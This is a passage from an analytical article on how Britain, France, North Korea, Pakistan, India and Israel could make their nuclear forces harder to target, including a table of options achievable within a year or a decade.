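France already has nuclear-capable aircraft, so it could rely more on them. In 2025 Britain announced that it would buy 12 F-35A fighters able to carry American nuclear bombs, but it couldn't use those bombs without American permission. An independent British air-launched weapon would need a new missile and probably a new warhead.

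Mobile land-based missiles might be worth considering for Britain and France. On the earlier assumptions, an attacker would need about 3,100 warheads to blanket Britain, more than Russia has deployed. But Britain depends on American submarine missiles and has no land-based replacement, and voters would probably object to nuclear convoys on crowded roads. France gave up its land-based missiles after the Cold War and would have to rebuild them.

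Closer coordination between Britain and France would be faster. British officials observed a French nuclear air exercise for the first time last winter, and the two governments have said they could coordinate their forces. Coordinated patrols could ensure that both navies had submarines at sea during a crisis. But a promise by either country to retaliate for an attack on the other would be as hard to believe as one between Russia and China.

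### What each could do in a year or a decade

These are rough judgements, apart from the dates for the new French submarine.

| State | Within about a year | Within about a decade |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Add decoys, use tunnels more and choose a successor to order retaliation | Build a quiet missile submarine and warning satellites |
| Pakistan | Disperse aircraft and launchers, add decoys and defend against drones | Build a submarine force with longer-range missiles |
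| India | Disperse launchers and keep more warheads ready | Maintain constant submarine patrols within range of major Chinese cities |
| Britain | Send out an extra submarine temporarily and coordinate patrols with France | Develop its own air-launched weapon or enlarge the submarine fleet |
| France | Disperse aircraft in a crisis and send out an extra submarine temporarily | Introduce a new submarine class, starting in 2036 according to Macron or 2037 according to Fayet |

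Israel is harder to assess because it neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. Its mix of land-based missiles, aircraft and submarines would partly make up for its small territory, but there is little public evidence of how it would respond if an enemy could track those forces.

Britain and France could use most of their quick options without giving more officers the power to start a nuclear war. North Korea and Pakistan would have more trouble, because dispersing usable weapons means trusting more crews with them. These two countries would do better to start with decoys and tunnels, which make an attack harder while the warheads stay under guard.
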